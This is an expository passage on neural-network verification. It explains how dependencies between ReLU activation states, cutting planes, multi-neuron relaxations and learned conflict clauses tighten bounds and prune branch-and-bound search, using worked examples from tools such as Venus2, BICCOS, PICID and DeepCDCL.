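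More recent work uses mined rules for other purposes. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) turns the neurons most characteristic of each class into readable rules that approximate the network. *BIRDNet* (2026) instead builds a network from implications mined by a statistical test, with one hidden unit per implication.

### Activation patterns that imply an output

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues mine rules that predict a network's answer from its activation states. They record the states of one layer on many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the answer from them. Each path through the tree gives a rule that certain states imply a certain answer, and they keep the rules that have no exceptions in the data. A verifier then tries to prove each rule for every input. If it finds a counterexample, they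 add the states of other neurons in the layer that are the same on all the recorded inputs that satisfy the rule. If that fails too, they fix the whole layer to its pattern on one of those inputs, and they discard the rule if the proof still fails.

On one of the aircraft networks, they found a pattern of neuron states in the fifth layer that covered 109,417 inputs, all classified as "clear of conflict". However, the verifier could prove that the pattern implies this answer only after they had fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. It then proved that every input in one test region produces all 48 states. Together, the two proofs took 7 minutes, while a direct proof took 31. Those 48 neurons never change state in that region, so much of the regularity comes from neurons with a constant state rather than from dependencies between neurons that vary.

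Rules without exceptions in training can fail on new data. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which presents a successor tool, gives three example rules for a digit classifier. They were right on 95, 100 and 80 percent of the test images they covered. The first rule uses activation states, and the other two use thresholds on neuron values.

They also mined rules that predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an image correctly. The rule for correct answers was right on 67 percent of the test images it covered. But the published recall figures imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 wrongly, so predicting a correct answer for every image would also be right 67 percent of the time. With 263,168 recorded values per image and fewer than 500 images, a decision tree can easily find rules that fit the training data by chance.

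Marabou proved the second digit rule in 15 seconds, but only within a box around the supporting training images and their values in the chosen layer. For the first rule, it excluded six of the nine wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

### Why an unproved implication cannot prune a proof

An example network from Gopinath and colleagues' 2019 paper shows what can go wrong. Its four hidden neurons have pre-activations

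z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₁ + x₂, z₃ = 0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂ and z₄ = −0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂.

The score for label 1 is h₃ − h₄, and the score for label 2 is h₄ − h₃. The paper lists five sample inputs: (0, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (4, 3) and (1, −1). On each of them, exactly one of neurons 3 and 4 is active, which suggests that neuron 4 is inactive whenever neuron 3 is active, and active whenever neuron 3 is inactive.

The dependency "4 active ⇒ 3 inactive" holds exactly. If neuron 4 is active, then h₂ > 5h₁, so 0.2h₂ is greater than 0.5h₁ and z₃ is negative. The converse, "3 inactive ⇒ 4 active", is false. At (0.65, 0.35), h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 1, so z₃ and z₄ are both −0.05.

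Suppose a verifier must prove that label 1 scores strictly higher than label 2 for all x₁ in [0.6, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4]. Neurons 1 and 2 are active throughout this box, so z₄ = −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂. This is at most zero, so neuron 4 is always inactive. If the verifier used the false implication, it would conclude that neuron 3 is always active and that label 1 always scores higher. But at (0.65, 0.35) both labels score zero, so the verifier would have accepted a false property.

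A larger sample makes such errors less likely but cannot exclude them. If a combination never appears in n independent random inputs, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 100,000 inputs, that bound is 0.003 percent, but a counterexample may lie among the few inputs that produce the combination.

Unproved rules can still be useful where an occasional error is acceptable. Gopinath and colleagues used mined patterns to skip the later layers of a digit classifier, which reduced computation time by 22 percent and lowered accuracy from 99.43 to 99.03 percent.

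A mined pattern is also safe if the verifier uses it as an assumption, because a badly chosen pattern may make the result less useful or lead to a counterexample but does not make the proof wrong. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) takes activation patterns shared by images of one class and uses a verifier to check whether every input with such a pattern gets that class. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest patterns that suffice for such proofs. It estimates them for larger networks, where verifying them is still impractical.

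Similarities between neurons that are found by sampling may also fail to hold on other inputs. In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) merge neurons that give similar outputs on sample inputs, which makes the network smaller and faster to verify. The merged network can behave differently from the original, so they bound the difference before applying a proof about the merged network to the original.

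### From candidates to proved dependencies

Samples can still help a verifier decide which dependencies to try to prove. The verifier could run the network on many inputs from the query's region and record which combinations of states occur for each pair of unstable neurons. It can skip the combinations that occur, since they are possible, and try to prove that the others are impossible.

For each candidate, the verifier then checks whether any input in the region produces the combination. A probe like Davis and Wu's can check all the candidates that share one assumed state. The verifier can then run slower, exact searches only on the candidates that the probe leaves unresolved. If a search finds an input that produces the combination, as it would at (0.65, 0.35) in the example, that input may eliminate other candidates too. The verifier adds only proved implications to the implication graph.

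The same procedure would bound the number of exact dependencies in a region. The number of combinations the verifier proves impossible is a lower bound, and the number that never appear in the samples is an upper bound. No one has counted the exact dependencies in a large trained network, either over the whole input space or within the small regions of robustness queries. Hu and Tian's edges allow exceptions, and verifiers' counts include only the dependencies their tests detect.

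## How do dependencies shrink the feasible region?

A verifier can pass a proved dependency to its solver as a linear inequality. Each of the four kinds limits two of the binary variables in the mixed-integer encoding, where aᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive:

| Dependency | Impossible combination | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| i active ⇒ j inactive | both active | aᵢ + aⱼ ≤ 1 |
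| i inactive ⇒ j active | both inactive | aᵢ + aⱼ ≥ 1 |
| i active ⇒ j active | i active, j inactive | aᵢ ≤ aⱼ |
| i inactive ⇒ j inactive | i inactive, j active | aⱼ ≤ aᵢ |

Each inequality excludes one of the four pairs of whole numbers and allows the other three.

These inequalities don't exclude any true behaviour of the network. If two neurons are never both active, no input satisfies the encoding with aᵢ = aⱼ = 1, so adding aᵢ + aⱼ ≤ 1 removes no real solutions. The exception is a pre-activation of exactly zero, where the encoding accepts both values of a and the inequality may exclude one of them. The input itself remains feasible, because counting zero as inactive satisfies every exact dependency. The inequality does shrink the relaxation, which lets aᵢ and aⱼ take any values between 0 and 1, by cutting off a triangle that covers half of this square. The search tree can shrink too,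 since the solver no longer has to derive that the combination is impossible.

### A bound proved without a split

The two neurons from the earlier example, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.5, are never both active when the inputs lie in [−1, 1]. A verifier might have to prove that h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 0.6. Neither output exceeds 0.5 and at most one is positive, so the true maximum of the sum is 0.5.

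Both pre-activations range from −3.5 to 0.5, so the big-M encoding contains h ≤ 0.5a and h ≤ z + 3.5(1 − a) for each neuron. Eliminating a gives h ≤ (z + 3.5)/8, and adding the two neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/8,

which reaches 0.75 at x₁ = 1. At the input (1, 0), for example, both pre-activations are −0.5 and both outputs are zero, but the relaxation allows a₁ = a₂ = 0.75 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.375. Since 0.75 is above 0.6, the verifier would have to split.

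The cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 excludes that point. It also gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(a₁ + a₂) ≤ 0.5, which proves the property without a split. The relaxation is still not exact, since at (1, 0) it allows h₁ = h₂ = 0.25.

Some cuts leave the first bound unchanged. In the small network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is, so the cut is a₁ ≤ a₂. Label B's maximum score under the relaxation was 1.5625, reached with h₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.625. Setting a₁ = 0 there satisfies the cut, so the maximum stays at 1.5625.

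This cut becomes useful after a split. If the solver fixes neuron 1 as active but keeps its old bounds, the relaxation still gives 1.5625 in that half. With the cut, a₁ = 1 forces a₂ = 1, both neurons become linear, and label B scores exactly 1. A verifier that recomputes its bounds after the split gets the same result without the cut.

### How many patterns a dependency removes

Each dependency forbids one of the four combinations of two neurons' states, regardless of the other neurons' states, so it rules out a quarter of the nominal patterns. Botoeva and colleagues describe this as reducing the space "by a factor of 1/4", meaning that three quarters remain.

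Each dependency between two neurons removes a quarter of the activation patterns, but several together usually remove less than the sum of their individual shares, because some patterns violate more than one. Two dependencies on separate pairs of neurons leave 9/16 of the patterns instead of half. A dependency that follows from others removes no further patterns. For example, "i active ⇒ j active" and "j active ⇒ k active" leave four of the eight patterns of i, j and k, and adding "i active ⇒ k active" still leaves four. If no two of ten neurons are ever active together, the 45 resulting dependencies leave 11 of the 1,024 patterns.

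These fractions overstate the work saved, because forbidding a pattern saves time only if the search would otherwise have reached it.

Overlapping dependencies can also give a stronger cut together than separately. Let three inputs lie in [−1, 1], and let three neurons have pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2.5, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2.5 and z₃ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5.

No two neurons can be active together, since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 5 is negative and the other pairwise sums are negative too. Each output is at most 0.5, so the true maximum of h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is 0.5. The big-M relaxation gives an upper bound of 1. The three pairwise cuts lower this only to 0.75, because they allow every a to be 0.5. But at most one neuron can be active, so a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1 also holds, and adding this inequality lowers the bound to 0.5. It is called a clique inequality in integer programming.

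### Cuts that depend on earlier splits

Botoeva and colleagues repeat their analysis during the search, so a dependency they find may hold in only one branch. The cut for that dependency must therefore include the ReLU states fixed in that branch.

For a dependency of neuron j on neuron i, let mᵢ be 0 if neuron i is in the state the dependency assumes and 1 otherwise. This makes mᵢ equal to either aᵢ or 1 − aᵢ. Define mⱼ in the same way for the state that the dependency forces on j. Finally, let r be the sum of a over the neurons that the branch fixed as inactive, plus the sum of 1 − a over those it fixed as active. The dependency cut is

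mⱼ ≤ mᵢ + r.

Their Theorem 1 proves that this cut is correct everywhere in the search. If a pattern agrees with every state fixed in the branch, r is 0, and the pattern satisfies the cut exactly when it satisfies the dependency. If the pattern disagrees with any of those states, r is at least 1, and the cut does not exclude it because mⱼ is at most 1.

For example, neurons with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ − 1 cannot all be active at once. In the branch where neuron 1 is active, neuron 3 must therefore be inactive whenever neuron 2 is active. This dependency gives the cut a₃ ≤ (1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁), which is equivalent to a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 2 and holds in every branch.

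Each fixed state weakens the cut outside its branch. The relaxation can satisfy a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 2 by setting all three variables to 2/3. If ten neurons are fixed as active in a branch, a "never both active" cut found there allows all twelve variables to be 11/12. Cuts found deep in the search therefore tighten the relaxation mainly in their own branch.

Some of these cuts may be weaker than necessary. The published algorithm recomputes bounds by setting the outputs of inactive neurons to zero, but makes no corresponding change for active ones. With plain interval arithmetic, the dependencies it finds therefore don't rely on the neurons that the branch fixed as active, so r need not include those neurons.

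Cuts also make each linear program larger, and many of them can slow the solver. Botoeva and colleagues' verifier, Venus, therefore adds cuts in only a fraction of the solver's callbacks, the points where the solver lets outside code run. On a digit classifier, Venus worked best when it analysed dependencies about once every 4,000 to 7,000 callbacks.

### Splitting neurons that fix many others

Venus lets the solver choose which neuron to split. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* describes a successor, Venus2, that uses dependencies to make this choice. Venus2 builds a dependency graph like Davis and Wu's implication graph. A neuron's dependency degree is the total number of states reachable in the graph from its "active" and "inactive" states. Venus2 splits the neuron with the highest degree.

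In each half, Venus2 also fixes every neuron that the chains reach, so the solver needs fewer binary variables. If the chains from one state reach both states of some neuron, that half has no solution and Venus2 discards it. In the earlier network with neurons P, N and D, where P and D always share a state and N has the opposite one, splitting P fixes all three in both halves. With the two neurons that are never both active, splitting one fixes the other only in the half where the first is active.

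Venus2 splits to a set depth, 4 or 7 in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's experiments, and then passes each subproblem to a mixed-integer solver. Building the graph takes time, so Venus2 uses one graph for several splits. It also starts with ordinary branch and bound, and switches to its own splits only if that search explores a set number of subproblems, between 500 and 10,000 depending on the network. Two other verifiers still solved more of the digit queries within 100 seconds, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute to the overhead of building graphs and encodings.

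On harder queries, the choice of neuron mattered. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.05, Venus2 solved all 25 queries in an average of 606 seconds. When it chose neurons at random, it solved 18, with an average of 1,105 seconds. (The averages count a timeout as 30 minutes.)

The degree is a sum over both halves of a split, so it does not favour balanced splits, unlike the scoring formula in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. It also does not measure how strongly the fixed neurons affect the output.

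### Relating outputs as well as states

A dependency cut limits which states can occur together. Some verifiers instead use a multi-neuron relaxation, which adds inequalities on the outputs and pre-activations of several neurons at once.

A dependency cut implies an inequality of this kind. Because h ≤ u·a, each a is at least h/u. If neurons 1 and 2 are never both active, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 therefore implies

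h₁/u₁ + h₂/u₂ ≤ 1.

For the pair in the box, this is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5. A verifier without binary variables can use this inequality to get the same first bound.

The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5 loses part of the dependency. Suppose the search fixes neuron 1 as active and keeps the old bounds. The cut on a₁ and a₂ then forces a₂, and therefore h₂, to be zero, but the inequality still allows h₂ = 0.3125 at the input (1, 0.5), where h₁ is zero. The convex hull of the two neurons' joint behaviour, the smallest convex set that contains it, would exclude this point, but describing the hull requires more inequalities. Rules about states also form chains across layers, which a SAT solver can follow without solving a linear program.

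Relations between neuron values can tighten bounds even where no dependency between activation states exists. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) analyses a network that computes the larger of two inputs in [0, 1] as x₂ + h, where h = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Only one neuron is unstable, so there is no pair of unstable neurons to relate. The triangle relaxation gives h ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, and so an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. Adding the inequality h ≤ 1 − x₂ lowers the bound to 1, the true maximum. A multi-neuron relaxation that groups only unstable neurons would not include this inequality, because it relates the unstable neuron to x₂, which a stable neuron carries forward.

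### The single-neuron barrier

If a verifier relaxes each ReLU using only its own pre-activation and output, the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation it can use. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this limit matters by solving the triangle relaxation exactly for classifiers of digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

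Salman and colleagues estimated the smallest change to an image that alters its label. The relaxation gives a lower bound on this change, and an attack that searches for such images gives an upper bound. The exact relaxation's lower bound was only slightly better than that of a faster existing approximation, and the upper bound was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger. A weak attack could explain part of this gap. But the relaxation was also far from the exact answers, computed by mixed-integer programming, for the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified.

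Dependency cuts can get past this barrier, as the drop from 0.75 to 0.5 in the example shows. A verifier can also get past it without relating neurons to each other. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes a neuron's output in terms of all its inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum. The tightest such relaxation over a box can need exponentially many inequalities. But given a point outside the relaxation, the paper's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of inputs to find an inequality that excludes the point, so a solver can add inequalities as needed.

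For the two neurons in the box, their formula includes

h₁ ≤ 0.25(1 + x₂) and h₂ ≤ 0.25(1 − x₂).

Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5, the same bound as the dependency cut. For the three neurons where at most one can be active, the formula gives a bound of 0.75, the same as the pairwise cuts, while the clique inequality gives the true maximum of 0.5. The two approaches can therefore complement each other. Venus uses both dependency cuts and "ideal cuts". The ideal cuts come from an earlier formulation, which Tjandraatmadja and colleagues say is as tight as their own.

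### Multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete too

A relaxation is complete if it gives exact bounds for every network. Mao and colleagues prove that no relaxation that handles one layer at a time is complete, even if it uses the exact convex hull of all the layer's neurons together. In their example, both inputs lie in [−1, 1] and the first layer has pre-activations

z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

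The rest of the network computes |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|. Since z₁ + z₂ = −2x₁ − 1 is at most 1, the outputs satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 if both neurons are active. If only one is active, its output can be as high as 2, so the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur. Any convex set containing these points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is zero. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of zero, although the true minimum is 1.

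Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as desired. Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem unless the group covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction below 100 percent, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which relaxing that fraction of the layers together fails. They insert layers that pass values through unchanged, so that no group spans both the part that creates the non-convex set and the part that exploits it.

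Splitting restores exact bounds. In the example, if neuron 1 is inactive, h₁ is zero and the lower bound is 1. If it is active, the convex hull of the possible outputs has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the lower bound is 0.5, at (1, 0.5). Splitting again on neuron 2 raises this bound to 1 in both halves. The first-layer neurons can take all four combinations of states, so they have no pairwise dependency that could replace these splits.

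Mao and colleagues show that the layer-by-layer hull gives exact bounds if the verifier divides the input region into convex pieces that stay convex after every layer. Dividing the region by activation pattern always works because the network is linear wherever the pattern is fixed. The verifier therefore needs at most as many pieces as there are patterns that occur. Patterns forbidden by an exact dependency never occur, so they don't count toward this limit.

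They also state that with single-neuron relaxations, branch and bound needs at least one piece for every pattern that occurs. This cannot be true of every network. The small network has three patterns in [−1, 1]², but the two pieces made by splitting neuron 1 are enough to give the exact range of h₂ − h₁. This difference is always 1 where neuron 1 is active and lies between 0 and 1 where it is inactive.

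*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* presents a complete verifier that uses multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound. Mao and colleagues later suggest the same combination, but incorrectly write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations.

### Relating only a few neurons

Computing multi-neuron inequalities for a whole network is slow. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time and use single-neuron relaxations for the rest. To choose the neurons, they adapt a rule for deciding which neuron to split. The rule scores each unstable neuron by the estimated width of the output range that remains after splitting it. They take the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

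Each inequality bounds a sum with one term for each chosen neuron. The term is the neuron's output minus a multiple of its pre-activation, and its coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. Two neurons give four such sums, three give 20 and four would give 72. The method bounds each sum for every combination of the neurons' states and keeps the weakest bound, so the inequality holds in all cases. It then uses linear programs to tighten the bounds on the other neurons.

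Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou. It runs only before the search, because repeating it in every subproblem would take too long. They compared three versions on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers, with a time limit of 235 minutes each:

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron only | 202 | 751 s |
| Multi-neuron for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
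| Multi-neuron for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Most of the gain came from a single network, which accounted for 65 of the 99 additional queries. It uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. On the one network that consisted mostly of standard ReLU layers, along with sign and maximum layers, the partial method and the single-neuron method each solved 18 of 36 queries. The partial method was also slower on many easy queries. The version that relates nearly all neurons did better on one network with multiplication and softmax layers, where it solved 36 queries and the partial method solved 29. Shmuel and Katz implemented that version themselves and leave comparison with established multi-neuron verifiers to future work.

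Computing the limits can also reveal that some combination of the chosen neurons' states is impossible. An impossible combination for two ReLU neurons is a dependency. Shmuel and Katz suggest passing these combinations to the search, but have not yet tried it.

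## How are forbidden combinations of several states learned during search?

A dependency relates two neurons, but some forbidden combinations involve more. For example, neurons with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ − 1 can never all be active, although any two of them can be active together. Neither testing pairs nor probing one neuron at a time finds this rule. Probing every group of three would find it, but 121 unstable neurons form 287,980 such groups with eight combinations each, so this would take about 2.3 million probes.

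Branch and bound finds some forbidden combinations as a by-product. Whenever it discards a subproblem, it has proved that no counterexample has all the states fixed on that branch. The verifier can record this as a clause requiring at least one of those states to be different. Elsaleh and colleagues call this a conflict clause, which they define as a clause that follows logically from the query. Learning such clauses is standard in SAT solvers. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a verifier built around the technique.

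### A branch with four splits

Take the two neurons of the small network and add two more, with four inputs in [−1, 1]:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, z₃ = x₃ and z₄ = x₄.

The output is y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄, and the forbidden outputs are those with y ≥ 1.2. This query has counterexamples, such as the input with all four coordinates equal to 1, and a correct clause must not exclude any of them. Suppose the search first explores the following branch:

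| Split | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| neuron 4 active | 6 |
| neuron 3 inactive | 5 |
| neuron 1 inactive | 2 |
| neuron 2 inactive | 1 |

The last bound is below 1.2, so the verifier discards the subproblem. The resulting clause is "neuron 4 is inactive, or at least one of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is active".

A clause with k states forbids one in 2ᵏ of all activation patterns, so this four-state clause forbids a sixteenth of them. However, it prunes nothing in the rest of the same search tree, because every remaining subproblem is on the opposite side of one of the four splits and so already satisfies the clause.

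NeuralSAT sometimes restarts, abandoning its splits but keeping its clauses, and a full-length clause can then prune the new tree. The other option is to shorten the clause. The split on neuron 4 did not lower the bound, so the clause can omit that neuron's state. The shorter clause also applies where neuron 4 is inactive, and the search does not have to refute the other three states a second time. Removing each state doubles the number of patterns that the clause forbids.

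### BICCOS: drop some splits and check again

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, present a method called BICCOS, which turns each refuted branch into a linear inequality:

Σ aᵢ over the active neurons − Σ aᵢ over the inactive neurons ≤ (number of active neurons) − 1.

With whole-number values, only the refuted combination violates it. In the example, the inequality is a₄ − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ ≤ 0.

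The same cut can be written as (1 − a₄) + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 1, with one term for each state. No term is negative, so if the inequality holds without one of the terms, it still holds when that term is added. The shorter cut therefore implies the longer one, even for the fractional values that a relaxation allows.

To choose which states to drop, BICCOS scores each split by how much it improved the bound. In the example, the scores are 0 for neuron 4, 1 for neuron 3, 3 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2. BICCOS also uses each split's Lagrange multiplier, a number from the bound computation that measures how much the split's constraint contributes to the final bound. It keeps every split with a nonzero multiplier and drops the others if their scores are below a threshold, which is the median in the published experiments. In the example, this removes neuron 4.

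BICCOS then recomputes the bound with only the remaining splits. If neurons 1, 2 and 3 are inactive, y equals h₄, which is at most 1 whatever state neuron 4 is in. The refutation still works, so BICCOS adds the cut

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 1.

The cut's soundness depends on this second computation, because the scores and multipliers are only heuristics. Zhou and colleagues warn that a split with a zero multiplier may still matter. In the example, fixing neuron 3 as inactive sets h₃ to zero directly. The multiplier measures only the effect of the additional constraint z₃ ≤ 0, which does not tighten the bound here. All four multipliers can therefore be zero, although the refutation fails without the split on neuron 3.

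The scores can also be misleading. Neuron 1 has the highest score only because the search happened to split it first. The refutation works without it, because neuron 1 is inactive whenever neuron 2 is.

BICCOS can also merge two cuts. For example, a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1 and a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0 add up to 2a₁ ≥ 1, so neuron 1 must be active. (The paper's version of this example has 0 on the right-hand side of the first cut and concludes a₁ ≥ 0, which is always true.)

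BICCOS explores the tree breadth-first because short branches give short cuts. Before the main search, it also grows several trees that start with different splits. A cut from one tree can prune another even if it has not been shortened, for the same reason that clauses become useful after a restart. BICCOS then keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees.

A linear cut can help earlier in the search than a clause in a SAT solver, because the cut is part of the relaxation and can tighten a bound before the search has split any of the neurons in the cut. The SAT solver can infer a new state from a clause only when all the other states in the clause are ruled out. Zhou and colleagues point out that clauses learned by SAT-based verifiers could also be added as cuts, but leave this to future work.

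### PICID: read the states off the proof

BICCOS has to repeat the bound computation to check whether a shorter clause is still valid. PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a verifier that combines Marabou with a SAT solver, avoids this by examining the proof it has already produced.

PICID describes a subproblem by linear equations and by an upper and lower bound on each variable. A proof of infeasibility is a weighted sum of the equations, which gives

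Σ cⱼxⱼ = 0,

where the xⱼ are all the variables of the encoding. To find the largest value that the left-hand side can take, the verifier uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If the result is negative, the sum cannot be zero and the subproblem has no solution. This is another form of the infeasibility certificate for half-spaces.

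In the example, the equation for the output is enough:

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − y = 0.

With all four states fixed, the left-hand side is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. PICID checks where each of these bounds came from. The three zeros come from the splits on neurons 1, 2 and 3, the bound h₄ ≤ 1 comes from the input region, and y ≥ 1.2 is the forbidden-output condition. PICID uses only these three splits to form the clause "at least one of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is active", which is the same clause BICCOS produces.

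Some bounds come from earlier deductions, which have proofs of their own. PICID removes deductions that the refutation doesn't need, then traces the rest back to splits or the original constraints. Suppose the search had split neuron 2 before neuron 1. With neuron 2 inactive, z₁ = z₂ − 1 is at most −1, so the verifier deduces h₁ ≤ 0 and discards the subproblem without splitting neuron 1. PICID traces h₁ ≤ 0 back to the split on neuron 2, and the clause is "at least one of neurons 2 and 3 is active". The length of the clause thus depends on the order of the splits.

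Each clause also comes with a proof that a separate program can check. The drawback is that PICID leaves out some of the fast bounding methods that other verifiers use, because proofs for them are hard to produce.

### DeepCDCL: shorten clauses in separate threads

*DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shortens clauses by elastic filtering, which *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* had already used for this purpose. The verifier allows each split's constraint to be violated by some amount, its slack, and a linear program minimises the total slack. The verifier then enforces the constraint with the largest slack and solves the program again, repeating this until no solution remains. The enforced constraints form the conflict.

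In the example, y must reach 1.2 and h₄ contributes at most 1, so the slack on neurons 1, 2 and 3 must total 0.2. The linear program might put all of it on neuron 3. Once the verifier enforces that neuron's split, the slack moves to neuron 2, and enforcing that split moves it to neuron 1. With all three enforced, the fourth linear program has no solution. Neuron 4 never needed slack, so the result is the same three states as before. The result can still contain an unnecessary state, because a constraint enforced early may become redundant once later ones are added.

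Solving a series of linear programs for every refuted branch takes a long time, so DeepCDCL does this outside the main search. Its solver threads put refuted branches into a shared pool and continue searching. Other threads take the newest branches from that pool, shorten them, and put the resulting clauses into a second pool. Every solver thread collects the new clauses at the start of its next step, including those from branches that other solver threads refuted. However, a clause may arrive after the search has passed the place where it would have helped.

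Bound propagation sometimes refutes a branch that the linear program cannot. Elastic filtering then enforces every constraint without reaching a conflict, so Liu and colleagues add a variant based on binary search, which first checks that all the constraints together are infeasible.

One of Liu and colleagues' queries shows how short clauses combine. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, DeepCDCL learned that neuron *a* cannot be active, and that neuron *b* cannot be active while *a* is inactive. Together, these clauses mean that *b* is never active. With *b* fixed as inactive, DeepCDCL found that a third neuron, *c*, cannot be active either. Another clause ruled out *a* and *c* both being inactive, which completed the proof. DeepCDCL explored 17 search states on this query and Marabou explored 179, but Liu and colleagues chose the query as an illustration, so the difference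 may not be typical.

### Vivification: remove states that the others imply

BICCOS, PICID and DeepCDCL all leave neuron 1 in the clause from this branch. Davis and Wu can remove it with their implication graph. They call this three-stage procedure vivification, after a similar one in SAT solving, and apply it to the clauses from PICID in Marabou and from BICCOS in α-β-CROWN.

First, the verifier uses the graph to remove any state implied by the other states in the combination. In the small network, neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is, so the graph contains the contrapositive "2 inactive ⇒ 1 inactive". The refuted combination "1, 2 and 3 inactive" therefore reduces to "2 and 3 inactive", and the cut becomes a₂ + a₃ ≥ 1. The verifier compares each state only with those still in the combination, so if two states imply each other, it keeps one of them.

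Next, the verifier assumes all the remaining states and follows their implications. If it derives that a neuron is both active and inactive, it traces each of those two states back to the assumption that led to it. Each derived state in the graph has a single cause, so at most two assumptions are responsible, and the new clause rules out that combination. If the formula also contains longer clauses learned earlier, more than two assumptions may be responsible, and the SAT solver returns the ones it used.

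These two stages compute no new bounds. If they find no conflict, the verifier fixes the states one at a time, recomputes the bounds after each, and stops when the states fixed so far are infeasible. It starts with the states that tightened the bounds most when probed. For example, if the combination is "4 active, 2 inactive and 3 inactive", the verifier fixes neuron 2 first, since that lowers the bound on y from 6 to 2. Fixing neuron 3 then lowers it to 1, which shows that these two states are already infeasible together, so the verifier stops and drops neuron 4 from the clause.

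Davis and Wu state that a clause that passes through this last stage unchanged is minimal, meaning that their bounding method can't find a conflict using fewer of its states. This isn't guaranteed, because the verifier tests the states in only one order. If it fixed neuron 4 first, then neuron 3 and then neuron 2, it would reach a conflict only at the end and keep all three states, although the states of neurons 3 and 2 are enough to cause the conflict.

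In experiments, vivification shortened the clause in 93 to 96 percent of attempts in Marabou and in 16 to 47 percent in α-β-CROWN, depending on the benchmark.

### Clauses that depend on the property

The shortest clause in the example, "at least one of neurons 2 and 3 is active", is true of every counterexample but not of every input. At the input (−1, −1, −1, 1), both neurons are inactive and y is 1, which is allowed. The clause is property-dependent because its proof used the condition y ≥ 1.2. The rule that the neurons with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ − 1 are never all active is property-free because its proof uses only the weights and biases.

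An example from Duong and colleagues shows how far the two kinds can differ. The inputs lie in [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], and the two hidden neurons have pre-activations

z₃ = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and z₄ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The output is h₄ − h₃ − 1, and positive outputs are forbidden. If neuron 4 is inactive, the output is at most −1, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "neuron 4 is active". It then refutes the case where neuron 4 is active and learns "neuron 4 is inactive". No input can satisfy both clauses, so there is no counterexample. Neither clause holds for every input to the network, since neuron 4 is inactive at (0, 0) and active at (1, 1).

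If a property holds, there are no counterexamples, so every possible clause is true of the query. A learned clause is useful because the verifier has already proved it and can apply it without repeating the work.

A Farkas proof shows which kind of clause it supports. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) lists the forbidden-output condition as a separate block of constraints. If the proof and the proofs of any deductions it relies on all give that block zero weight, the clause holds for every input in the region. The paper's lemma on learned clauses extends this conclusion to every Farkas proof, including those that use the output condition. That claim is too strong, as the input (−1, −1, −1, 1) in the example shows.

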